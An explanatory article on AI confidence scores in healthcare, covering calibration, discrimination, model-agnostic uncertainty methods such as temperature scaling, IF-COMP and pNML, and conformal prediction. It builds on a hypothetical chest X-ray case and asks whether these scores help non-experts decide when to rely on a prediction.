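# Model-agnostic confidence scores and non-expert decisions about trusting AI predictions in healthcare

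## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A confidence score is a number, label or phrase that indicates how likely a particular prediction by an AI system is to be right. Chest X-ray software prints one beside each abnormality it marks, chatbots give one on request, and a system that filters job applications can attach one to each decision. Uncertainty quantification refers to the methods that produce and test such scores. Some of these methods suit only one kind of model, while "model-agnostic" methods apply to many.

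Most people who see confidence scores have no training in machine learning. A non-expert here is anyone who must act on a prediction without that training, which can include a patient, a recruiter, or a physician with thirty years of practice. The question is whether a confidence score helps non-experts decide which predictions to act on.

### A chest X-ray at 90%

In a hypothetical case, a man of seventy arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and the physician orders a chest X-ray. When she opens the image, a software tool has already outlined an area at the base of the right lung and labelled it "pleural effusion, 90%". A pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid between the two membranes around the lung. Doctors diagnose most effusions by chest X-ray, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, although the image cannot show which kind of fluid it is. The physician knows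 this, but she has never studied machine learning and does not know how much to trust the 90%.

Emergency physicians already work with tools like this. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, tested one called hChestXR at a teaching hospital in Mardin, Türkiye. It gives each of eight findings a score from 1 to 100 and counts anything above 50 as positive. For 920 patients, they compared its output with a CT scan taken within four hours of the X-ray. hChestXR flagged an effusion in 208 patients, and CT confirmed 178 of those. The tool missed 39 of the 217 effusions CT showed.

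So a flagged effusion was real about 86% of the time. That figure combines every score from 51 to 100, and it comes from patients who all had a CT, among whom disease is more common than among emergency patients in general. The physician cannot tell from it how often a score of 90 is right.

### How an image becomes a percentage

An X-ray enters the software as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) passes the grid through many layers of multiplication and addition and produces one raw number for each possible answer. Raw numbers can be any size, so a last step converts them into probabilities. The softmax function, a common choice for this step, raises e to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by the total.

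If the raw number is 2.2 for "effusion" and 0 for "no effusion", softmax gives e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + e^0), or 9.03 / 10.03, which is 90%. Doubling the raw numbers for every patient would raise this patient's 90% to 98.8%, but it would not change the tool's answer or the order of patients from most to least likely to have an effusion.

To train the model, engineers repeatedly run it on images with known answers and adjust the multipliers inside its layers so that the right answers get higher probabilities. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports that one commercial tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, was trained on 262,445 adult radiographs, 115,766 of them abnormal. The tool gives a separate score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings. The scores need not add up to 100, since a patient can have an effusion and an enlarged heart at once.

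Training fits the probabilities to the training images, and only a check on new patients can show whether they hold for the next patient. Some of the numbers on these screens are also hard to read as probabilities at all. Siemens' AI-Rad Companion, for example, grades each finding from 1 to 10. Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023) checked it on 499 patients in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*. Findings graded 10 were real in 80% of cases for lung lesions, 64% for consolidation (lung tissue that looks denser than it should) and 30% for pneumothorax (air around the lung). The last figure is very rough because it rests on about ten flagged images. Still, a physician who took "10 out of 10" to mean "almost certain" would have overestimated the chance that the finding was real for all three conditions.

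Developers also differ in what they make the confidence score reflect. The research system in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* was designed so that opacities that are easier to see on the X-ray can get higher confidence values, which mixes how visible a finding is with how likely it is. Verbal labels can also mean different things for different findings. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, 42% of the effusions that the software labelled "doubtful" were present, compared with 11% of the "doubtful" pneumothoraces.

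Some tools also hide findings with low scores. AI-Rad hides every finding graded 5 or below, and *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* describes a hospital that ran Lunit's software with a display limit of 15%. When such a tool shows nothing, the physician gets no score for "no effusion", as happened with all 39 missed effusions in Mardin.

### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

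A score is calibrated when it matches how often the tool's predictions are correct. For example, CT confirms 90% of the effusions that a calibrated tool scores at 90%. Even with perfect calibration, the other 10% are false alarms, and because calibration describes a group of patients, it doesn't show whether the seventy-year-old man's result is one of them.

The tool is overconfident when its scores are higher than the share of its predictions that are right, for example when it prints 90% but only 70 of every 100 such patients have an effusion. Underconfidence is the reverse. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) shows that both do harm, using an imagined cancer system that hands a case to a doctor whenever it puts the chance of error above 5%. If the system is underconfident, it takes up the doctor's limited time with cases it had right. An overconfident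 system keeps cases it should have handed over, so some patients get unnecessary treatment and others go without treatment they need.

Discrimination is how well a score separates right predictions from wrong ones. A tool discriminates well if it scores real effusions in the 90s and false alarms in the 60s. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, published in August 2026, had two chatbots read heart tracings and state their confidence. Both discriminated too poorly for anyone to pick out the errors from their scores. Gemini's stated confidence averaged 93.9% when its diagnosis was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, and ChatGPT's averaged 75.1% and 72.7%.

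Medical statisticians usually apply the word "discrimination" to patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which a model gives higher probabilities to people who have the disease than to people who do not. The standard measure is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

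A score can discriminate well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and had an AUROC of 0.91 in their data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, because the order of the patients would stay the same, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would get a score below 1%. In Mardin, 217 of 920 patients had an effusion, so a tool that gave every patient a 24% probability of effusion would have been calibrated almost exactly but useless for distinguishing patients with an effusion from those without. Readers therefore need to know which property was measured when a tool's scores are described as "accurate".

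### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. If the physician thinks highly of the X-ray tool but still checks every image herself, she trusts it but barely relies on it. She may also distrust the tool but follow it anyway because no radiologist is on duty.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Appropriate reliance means following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct one.

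High agreement with a good tool is not evidence of appropriate reliance. A physician in Mardin who accepted every flagged effusion would have been right in 178 of 208 cases, but would also have accepted all 30 false alarms. To do better, she needs a way to tell the false alarms from the correct flags. A confidence score might provide one if it discriminates between correct and incorrect predictions. Most of the evidence on how people behave comes from other settings: in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices in the task.

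### Who can compute a score

"Model-agnostic" refers to the kinds of model a method suits. It doesn't specify how much of the model someone must be able to see to use the method, so not everyone can necessarily apply it to every model. There are roughly three levels of access.

At the lowest level, where patients are, a person has only the model's outputs. The seventy-year-old man can at most read the 90% on his report. With a chatbot, he could also ask the same question again or ask a different chatbot. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, from March 2026, describes a method based on this idea, in which researchers compare a model's answer with answers from other companies' models and treat disagreement as a warning.

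The next level adds a set of cases with known answers. A hospital can have this because it holds the CT scans and the later diagnoses. With enough of them, it can work out how often a score of 90 was right among its own patients. In practice, access may be less complete. Damar and Yaman had CT results for all 920 patients but could not access the scores of 50 and below, so they did no calibration analysis. An employer that buys a hiring system is in a worse position than a hospital, because it learns how people perform only if it hires them.

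The highest level includes the model's internals and its training data, and normally only the manufacturer has both. The maker of hChestXR does not disclose the details of its architecture and training data, so no one in Mardin could have used a method that needs them. *Position Paper* (Fan, 2025) makes a related distinction between methods that work on a finished model and methods that require retraining it, which again only the maker can do. A method can therefore be model-agnostic in the full technical sense and still be unavailable to everyone who has to act on the prediction.

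### The claim, and what has to be true for it to hold

*When to trust an AI model*, a July 2024 MIT News release by Zewe, describes a new way of computing confidence scores. Zewe calls the technique, IF-COMP, model-agnostic and writes that it could give end users, "many of whom lack machine-learning expertise", better information for deciding whether to trust a model's predictions. The release says this matters in settings such as detecting disease in medical images and filtering job applications. It illustrates calibration with pleural effusion: when a model predicts the condition with 49% confidence, such predictions should be right 49% of the time.

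The "could" in that sentence marks a prediction about people, drawn from results about models. The prediction may be true, but *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024), the underlying paper, reports its main experiments on standard sets of small photographs and handwritten digits, without medical images or users. Its method also needs access to the model's internals and training data. Bhatt and colleagues had earlier expressed the same hope more carefully, writing that uncertainty can help people understand when to trust a prediction if it is well calibrated and well communicated.

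Those are two conditions, and for the physician with the 90% on her screen there are more. For the claim to come true, all of these have to hold:

1. Somebody can compute the score with the access they have.
2. The score matches outcomes. Of the effusions scored at 90%, about 90% are real, and false alarms tend to score lower.
3. It still does so in this hospital and for this group of patients, who may differ from the people on whom the maker checked it.
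4. The score bears on the decision at hand. If she would order the same scan at 60% as at 90%, the difference is of no use to her. Van Calster and colleagues warn that good discrimination and calibration do not by themselves show that a model can aid a decision.
5. The user reads it correctly. Fan argues that a single number can feel opaque to clinicians, who may want to know whether the doubt comes from a flaw in the image or from a shortage of similar patients in the training data. Patients need an explanation they can follow and that does not alarm them needlessly.
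6. Her decisions improve. She follows the tool more often when it is right and overrules it more often when it is wrong.

The second condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because a physician who had learnt that a score of 90 from this tool means 70 could still use it well. But to learn that, she would need a tally of past scores and CT results, and the printed score is meant to make that unnecessary. She can check very little of the list herself. The first three conditions depend on the manufacturer and the hospital, and she will find out about the last only if someone tells her afterwards which of her patients had fluid around the lung.

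## Computing a confidence score for a model someone else built

A statistician can correct a tool's scores using only its past scores and the diagnoses that later tests confirmed. Other methods also need the images, the model's internals or its training data. IF-COMP needs both the internals and the training data.

### Correcting the score the tool already prints

Temperature scaling relies on a single constant, the temperature T. Before the softmax step, it divides every raw number z by T:

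probability of answer i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the raw numbers are 2 for "effusion" and 0 for "no effusion". With T = 1, softmax gives e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. With T = 2, the raw numbers become 1 and 0, and the result is 73%. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, so it suits an overconfident tool, and one below 1 pushes them away. To choose T, the statistician tries different values on the cases with known answers and keeps the one that gives the right answers the highest probability overall. Ng and colleagues credit this use of temperature to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues.

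Hospitals rarely see a model's raw numbers. But when there are only two possible answers, softmax depends only on the difference between the raw numbers, which can be calculated from the printed probability p as log(p / (1 − p)). A printed 90% corresponds to a difference of 2.2. Halving that gives 1.1, which softmax converts to 75%. This works only if the tool prints a probability, so it can't be done with a grade from 1 to 10, like the ones AI-Rad Companion gives.

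Platt scaling multiplies the recovered difference by one constant and then adds another, and the added constant can lower every score at once. Temperature scaling can't do that, because the temperature that brings 90% down to 75% also brings 10% up to 25%.

Isotonic regression sorts the cases with known outcomes by score and fits a series of steps that never go down, instead of a curve with a fixed formula. Suppose 75 of 100 flags scored in the 80s were real effusions, but only 70 of 100 scored in the 90s. The method merges the two groups and gives all 200 patients a confidence score of 72.5%. It can follow almost any pattern of error, but each step is estimated only from the cases inside it, so it needs more data than the other two methods.

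In all three methods, the new score depends only on the old one, so two patients who both had 90% will both get the same new score, say 70%. That may be accurate for the pair as a group, but it doesn't help the physician guess which of them is the false alarm. Telling them apart requires information that the original score doesn't contain.

### Getting more out of a closed product

The tool's behaviour on slightly altered images is one source of extra information. Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, changed each CT scan in six ways, including rotation, added noise and motion blur, at three strengths each. They ran all 18 altered scans and the original through the model. Their method, DualTTA, uses labelled scans to learn a weight for each alteration, then blends the weighted average with the original score.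 It keeps the model's original answer unless the average indicates over ten percentage points more confidence than the original score.

Le and colleagues tested DualTTA on two tasks. For bleeding inside the skull, it reduced the expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between scores and outcomes) from 0.051 to 0.029. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.032 without extra runs of the model. For pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries, DualTTA reduced the error from 0.239 to 0.109, while temperature scaling left it at 0.242. Temperature scaling would fail this way if the scores were consistently too high, although Le and colleagues do not give a cause. They did not try Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which need only the scores and labelled scans they already had.

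The embolism result is limited because the model could hardly distinguish patients with an embolism from those without one. Its AUROC was about 0.65, and none of the averaging methods clearly raised it. Le and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), where lower is better. DualTTA improved it from 0.231 to 0.185. However, 24% of the scans showed an embolism, so a tool that gave every patient a probability of 24% would have scored about 0.182, slightly better than DualTTA. The "closed products" in this study were also models that the researchers had trained themselves and treated as closed.

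Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, studied a commercial bleeding detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. They trained five models of their own to do the same job and counted how many agreed with the product on each of 2,919 head scans. When all five agreed, the product was right in 1,479 of 1,617 cases (91%). When at least one disagreed, it was right in 848 of 1,302 (65%). Agreement therefore separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones, and a hospital can measure it without access to the product's internal workings.

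This method takes considerable resources, though. Fang and colleagues had 18,370 scans to train their models on, and performance improved with more data up to about 10,000 scans. On another 138 scans, all five models agreed with the product and all six were wrong. Most of these showed very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. A radiologist who took unanimous agreement as proof would have had no warning of these errors.

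Another approach compares the patient with patients whose outcomes are known. Houston and Cosma (2023), in *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty*, use seven measures of how hard a case is, including how mixed the outcomes of the most similar patients were, how unusual the patient is, and whether the patient's features point towards different outcomes. Their software sorts known cases into overlapping groups by these measures and calculates the model's error rate in each group. It then gives a new patient the average of those error rates, weighted by how well the patient fits each group.

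Houston and Cosma tested this method on 4,559 patients with sepsis, using ten kinds of model that predicted death within 30 days. For nine of the ten, the method identified the model's errors better than the model's own probabilities did, as measured by AUROC. The AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.79 for logistic regression, but only from 0.75 to 0.76 for random forests. The exception was the support vector machine, where it fell from 0.71 to 0.61. One advantage for non-experts is that the measures can be put into ordinary sentences, such as "patients like this one had very different outcomes", though Houston and Cosma did not test whether such sentences help anyone.

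In their analysis of other medical datasets, being unlike the training cases made errors more likely for logistic regression and less likely for three other kinds of model, but made no clear difference for most of the rest. This matters for methods that treat unfamiliarity as a warning sign, such as the one in *End-User Confidence in Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictions Applied to Biomedical Data* (Peracchio and Nicora, 2025). The method marks the regions where cases diverge from the training data and stores them in a compact file. A user can then get a confidence score in under 0.2 milliseconds without the training data or the model's algorithm, although presumably someone with the training data must prepare the file first. The scores agreed closely with those of earlier methods (an F-score above 0.965, where 1 is full agreement), but this is weaker evidence than agreement with patients'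 actual outcomes.

### Refitting the model under every possible answer

Predictive normalized maximum likelihood, or pNML, measures how easily the model could have learnt a different answer for the same patient. *Deep pNML*, a 2019 paper that adapts the idea to neural networks, sets out the procedure. For the seventy-year-old man's X-ray it would go like this:

1. Add his X-ray to the training data with the label "effusion".
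2. Refit the model to the enlarged data.
3. Read off the probability that the refitted model gives to "effusion" for this X-ray.
4. Start again from the original training data and do the same with every other possible label.
5. Divide each probability by the sum of them all.

In symbols, with p_y for the model refitted under label y:

q(y) = p_y(y) / Σ p_y′(y′)

Zewe's news release uses the example of effusion and oedema, which in the lung means fluid in the tissue. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two answers and that the man can have only one of them. The model gives effusion 0.95 after refitting with the label "effusion", and gives oedema 0.60 after refitting with "oedema". The two numbers come from different models, so they need not add up to 1. The confidence in effusion is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. If the model had given oedema only 0.10, the confidence would have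 been 0.95 / 1.05, or 90%, because the training data would have been less compatible with oedema.

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it also gives pNML the smallest possible worst-case loss relative to a model that was given the right answer in advance. If the truth is effusion, that model gives it 0.95 and pNML gives it 0.613, which is lower by a factor of 1.55. If the truth is oedema, the figures are 0.60 and 0.387, and the factor is again 1.55. Any other split would reduce one factor but increase the other, so the larger factor would exceed 1.55. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) uses the logarithm of the sum as a confidence measure. Here that is 0.44 (log 1.55) for the doubtful X-ray and 0.05 (log 1.05) for the clear one.

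The same work points out that the procedure extends to any learning method that makes predictions from a training set, so in principle pNML is about as model-agnostic as a method can be. In practice, it requires retraining the model for every possible answer for every patient, and it breaks down with large neural networks because they can memorise almost anything. Ng and colleagues took 60 small images, gave each one all ten possible labels in turn, and retrained a network from scratch for each of the 600 combinations. The network learnt nearly every label with a probability close to 1. Dividing each probability by the sum of the ten then gives every answer about 10%, whatever the image.

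### How IF-COMP avoids the refitting

Ng and colleagues first address the memorising with a restricted refit, which penalises changing the model's outputs on the training cases and moving its multipliers far from their original values. The model can then adopt the new label only as far as its earlier learning stays in place. If the model is overconfident, the penalty becomes too strict, and the refit cannot make unlikely labels any more probable. They therefore soften the outputs with a temperature beforehand, as in temperature scaling.

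Then they skip the refit and estimate its result with an influence function, a tool from classical statistics. An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if someone added one more data point. It has two ingredients. The first is the gradient, which gives, for each multiplier in the network, how much a small change would raise or lower the probability of the label under test. The second is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's outputs on the training data react when the multipliers move. A label gets a high influence value, I(y), if the multipliers can shift in its favour without disturbing the training cases much. The estimate for the refitted model is then

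p_y(y) ≈ p(y) × (1 + α·I(y)/n)

where p(y) is the original probability after softening, n is the number of training cases and α is a weight that the user sets. The last step is the same as in pNML: divide by the sum.

In an invented example, two patients both start at 90% for effusion and 10% for oedema. For the first, the formula multiplies the 90% by 1.05 and the 10% by 5.05, which gives 0.945 and 0.505. Dividing 0.945 by their sum gives 65% confidence in effusion. The second patient's image leaves less room for change, so the factors are 1.005 and 1.405, and the confidence is 87%. Temperature scaling would have given both patients the same score.

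The Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every multiplier. ResNet-18, the larger of the two networks in the experiments, has about 11 million multipliers, so its matrix is too large to store or invert. Ng and colleagues use an established approximation, EKFAC, which handles each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. This requires two passes through the training data, which only have to be done once for each model. After that, each new image needs one gradient calculation per possible answer.

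The closest competing method, ACNML, also approximates pNML, but it actually adjusts the multipliers for each possible answer. IF-COMP was 7 to 15 times faster. On ResNet-18 with ten possible answers, IF-COMP took 0.016 seconds per image and ACNML took 0.232. With a hundred answers, they took 0.19 and 2.3 seconds, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers.

To measure how much accuracy the shortcut loses, Ng and colleagues also carried out the restricted refit for 600 image-label pairs and compared the results. For photographs like the training images, the estimate had a correlation of 0.93 with the refit result, and the correlation stayed high for photographs of other kinds of object. It fell considerably for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training images, as it did for every rival method. This is a weakness in a warning system, since very unfamiliar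 images are among those for which a user most needs a warning.

### What the tests of IF-COMP found

The main calibration test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs 32 pixels wide, in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Ng and colleagues trained on clean photographs and tested on copies damaged in 19 ways, each at five levels of severity. They compared IF-COMP with ACNML, several Bayesian methods and an ensemble of 30 separately trained networks.

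At the mildest severity level, all the methods did about equally well. At level two, only the ensemble beat IF-COMP, and at levels three to five IF-COMP had the lowest calibration error. IF-COMP also did better at every level than the same network with only temperature scaling, so the influence function itself helps. In a more detailed check on pixelated images, every method got much worse at the highest severity.

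These results depend on tuning. Ng and colleagues chose the temperature and the weight α on a separate set of images damaged to varying degrees. Smaller values of α worked better for cleaner images, and larger values for noisier ones. They present this as a choice for the practitioner, who can decide which images matter most. A hospital would have to make that choice before it knew how far its future X-rays would differ from the model maker's.

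The second test was whether IF-COMP could recognise images that belong to none of the categories the network had learnt. An X-ray tool faces a similar problem if someone gives it a picture of a knee. The score was a version of the logarithm of the sum in pNML, and the AUROC values are out of 100 rather than 1. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, IF-COMP reached 92.23 on foreign images that looked similar to the training set and 95.63 on images that did not. Both figures beat all 20 rival methods, but by small margins. A much simpler method, based on the distance to the nearest training images, got 90.64 and 92.96. For a network trained on handwritten digits, IF-COMP was nearly perfect, at 99.40 and 99.97.

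On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it scored 79.40 and 79.41 and ranked in the middle, behind the nearest-image method on both measures. It had won easily on ten categories, and it is hard to say which result better indicates how it would perform in radiology.

The third test was to find training images with wrong labels, which would help a manufacturer audit its data. When the errors came from human annotators, IF-COMP found them with an AUROC of 96.86 on CIFAR-10 and 49.52 on CIFAR-100. No method did better than chance on these CIFAR-100 errors.

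In the release, Zewe summarises the three tests by saying the system was faster and more accurate than other methods. That fits most of the CIFAR-10 results, but the CIFAR-100 results were mixed. Zewe also writes that the technique can be applied to huge models in healthcare, but the largest network in the calibration, labelling and foreign-image tests was a ResNet-18, which is small by current standards.

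IF-COMP works on neural networks of many designs, but it is not fully model-agnostic because it requires gradients, which some common models in medicine, such as random forests, do not have. Houston and Cosma's method needs only a model's answers on known cases, so it works on those models too.

### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

The two best-known alternatives, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, both average several predictions. To build an ensemble, engineers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to be similar on familiar cases and to differ on unusual ones, so the average is less confident where they differ. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. Engineers often train networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each step. If they leave it on after training, the network gives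 a slightly different prediction each time it runs on the same image.

They differ mainly in cost, and neither is open to the buyer of a closed product.

| Method | What the user needs | Extra training | Work per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression | Scores and known answers | None | 1 run |
| DualTTA (Le and colleagues) | A tool that accepts altered scans, known answers | None | 19 runs |
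| Monitoring models (Fang and colleagues) | The tool's answers and thousands of labelled scans | 5 models | 1 run of the tool, 5 of the other models |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The model itself, with dropout built in | None | 30 runs (Ng and colleagues) or 100 (Le and colleagues) |
| Ensemble | The training data and the model's design | 3 models (Le and colleagues) or 30 (Ng and colleagues) | 1 run of each model |
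| IF-COMP | The model's gradients and training data | Two passes through the training data | 1 gradient calculation per possible answer |

An ensemble of 30 networks takes a lot of computation, but three were enough to help in Le and colleagues' study. The ensemble cut the calibration error from 0.051 to 0.031 for bleeding, but only from 0.239 to 0.224 for embolism. It also had the best Brier score of any method for bleeding. Monte Carlo dropout barely changed the calibration error on either task, despite its 100 runs per scan. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) attribute its continued wide use to simplicity and effectiveness, and list medical applications such as classifying tissue samples in cancer care. They also note that uncertainty methods of any kind are not yet common practice in clinical applications.

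Ensembles do not always perform well on medical data either. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on four medical datasets, two of them from a long-running health study in Singapore. For colorectal cancer, the ensemble's uncertainty tended to be lower when its error was larger, the opposite of what a user needs, though the result varied a lot between runs.

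Wang and colleagues' own method trains an extra network to reconstruct the patient's data from the model's internal summary of that data, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of doubt. Like IF-COMP, it needs the model's internals and the training data. For lung cancer, it separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.814 for entropy, which measures how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over the possible answers. For colorectal cancer, both reached 0.812. With only two possible answers, entropy is the model's own probability in another form, so on these two tasks the extra network did little or no better than the model's ordinary score.

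### Medical tests and successors of IF-COMP

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested IF-COMP on medical images or patient records. Related work has addressed other problems. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), which cites IF-COMP, is about tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. According to Zewe's release, the researchers wanted to try the approach on large language models next.

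The most closely related method is in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025), which is mainly about conformal prediction, a way of giving a set of answers instead of one. The paper also uses influence functions to estimate how a network would have turned out on slightly different training data. On handwritten digits, this gave better calibrated scores than Monte Carlo dropout, but it took 180 seconds instead of 20 and was slightly less accurate (82.1% against 84.4%).

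A medical test of IF-COMP would not be hard to design. It could use Le and colleagues' two CT tasks, which already include temperature scaling, dropout and an ensemble for comparison, and the researchers have full access to the models they trained. Testing a product that hospitals use would require the manufacturer to compute the scores itself or share the model's gradients and training images.

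## Replacing one answer with a set of answers that carries a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer, such as "effusion, 90%", with a list of possible diagnoses called a prediction set. It guarantees how often these sets contain the true diagnosis, a rate called coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) traces the method to work by Gammerman, Vovk and their research group in the 1990s.

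### From 99 past patients to a list of diagnoses

The most common version is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure for any model that gives a probability to each possible answer. Suppose an X-ray tool classifies each patient's image as effusion, oedema, pneumonia or normal, and exactly one of the four is correct.

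1. The hospital holds back 99 patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose images played no part in training the model.
2. For each of them it calculates a misfit, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 70%, the misfit is 0.30. If the model gave it 5%, the misfit is 0.95.
3. It sorts the misfits from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of held-back patients and α is the error rate it will accept. For a 90% target that is 100 × 0.9, so the 90th smallest. Say this misfit is 0.85.
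4. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis whose misfit would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives the seventy-year-old man 60% for effusion, 25% for oedema, 10% for pneumonia and 5% for normal, his set is {effusion, oedema}. A higher coverage target makes the sets larger. For 95% coverage, the hospital would take the 95th smallest misfit. If that were 0.92, the threshold would drop to 8% and his set would also include pneumonia. At 100%, the set would have to contain all four diagnoses, so it would not help the physician choose among them.

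The procedure doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it does need the probability the tool gave the true diagnosis for every held-back patient, including those the tool got wrong. Damar and Yaman could not have followed it because they could not see hChestXR's low scores.

Conformal prediction also works for numbers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who tells a patient how far a drug is likely to lower his blood pressure. The misfit is the gap between the predicted and the actual drop. If the 90th smallest gap among 99 past patients is 8 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg, the patient's range is 4 to 20 mmHg. In this simple version, every patient gets a range of the same width. Angelopoulos and Bates describe another version in which the model predicts a lower and an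 upper limit for each patient, and the held-back cases only correct those limits.

### Why the guarantee holds

Add the new patient to the 99 held-back ones and rank all 100 misfits. If nothing sets the new patient apart from the others, his misfit is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Those are exactly the cases in which the true diagnosis clears the bar. In general:

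1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 99 held-back patients and a 90% target, the probability lies between 90% and 91%. (The upper limit assumes that no two misfits are equal.)

The condition that nothing sets the new patient apart is called exchangeability. It means that the 100 cases would have been just as likely to come in any other order. It holds if the hospital picks the held-back patients at random from the same stream of patients that the tool will serve. It can fail if they come from another hospital, or from before the hospital replaced its scanner. The guarantee needs no other assumption about the disease or the images, and it holds even if the model is inaccurate.

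High coverage is no evidence that a model is accurate. If the tool ignored the X-ray and printed random numbers, the procedure would still reach 90% coverage, but only because each diagnosis, true or not, would appear in about 90% of the sets. The average set would contain 3.6 of the four diagnoses. A buyer comparing two tools with the same coverage should therefore ask how large their sets are.

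The 90% is also an average over the different samples of 99 patients that a hospital might have drawn. A hospital draws only one sample, and depending on which patients are in it, its sets might cover anywhere from about 84% to 95% of its future patients. With 1,000 held-back patients, coverage would usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

### An average over patients

Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a patient, John Smith, whose 95% set is {B, D}, which they explain as meaning that he has "either B or D with 95% probability". The guarantee doesn't support this reading, although most people would read the set this way. In the hypothetical X-ray case, the man's list contains effusion at 60% and oedema at 25%. If those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, his list has an 85% chance of containing the correct answer. A woman whose X-ray gets 99% for effusion has the list {effusion},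 and her chance is 99%. Both lists are labelled with 90% coverage, which is not the right figure for either patient.

Coverage can also differ between whole groups. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a method with a 5% error rate overall that errs for 10% of men and no women. In Barber and colleagues' example, a doctor's statements are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25. The basic guarantee allows both cases, and the size of such gaps between real groups of patients has to be measured. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the misfit measure in the worked example gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones more than necessary. They also describe a variant, adaptive prediction sets, which adds answers from the most likely down until their total probability passes a threshold.

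Rare diagnoses have a similar problem. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) points out that average coverage weights each answer by how common it is. A tool could therefore miss a rare diagnosis that an emergency physician most needs to see. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, the tool could leave it off the list every time and still reach 90% coverage overall by including the correct diagnosis for just under 92% of the other patients.

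A hospital can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using only the held-back patients who had it. Coverage is then 90% among patients with pneumothorax and also among patients with effusion. But if there are fewer than nine held-back cases of a diagnosis, the formula in step 3 gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only way to keep the guarantee is to put that diagnosis in every patient's set. Ding and colleagues propose blending each separate threshold with the common one. This makes the sets smaller but lowers the overall guarantee from 90% to 80%, although coverage stayed close to the original target in their tests, which used photographs of plants and animals.

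### Coverage for every kind of patient is impossible

The man with the 90% on his report would like a guarantee for patients exactly like him. Lei and Wasserman showed in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) that no useful method can provide that guarantee without further assumptions, and Vovk proved a version of this result for lists of diagnoses.

An X-ray contains so many brightness values that, in practice, no two X-rays are identical, so the held-back patients include nobody exactly like this man. Without an assumption that links him to patients who look similar, his kind of patient might have any of the four diagnoses, and nobody could tell which from the data. A method that lists the correct diagnosis 90% of the time for every exact kind of patient, whatever the truth turns out to be, must therefore give each diagnosis at least a 90% chance of being on his list.

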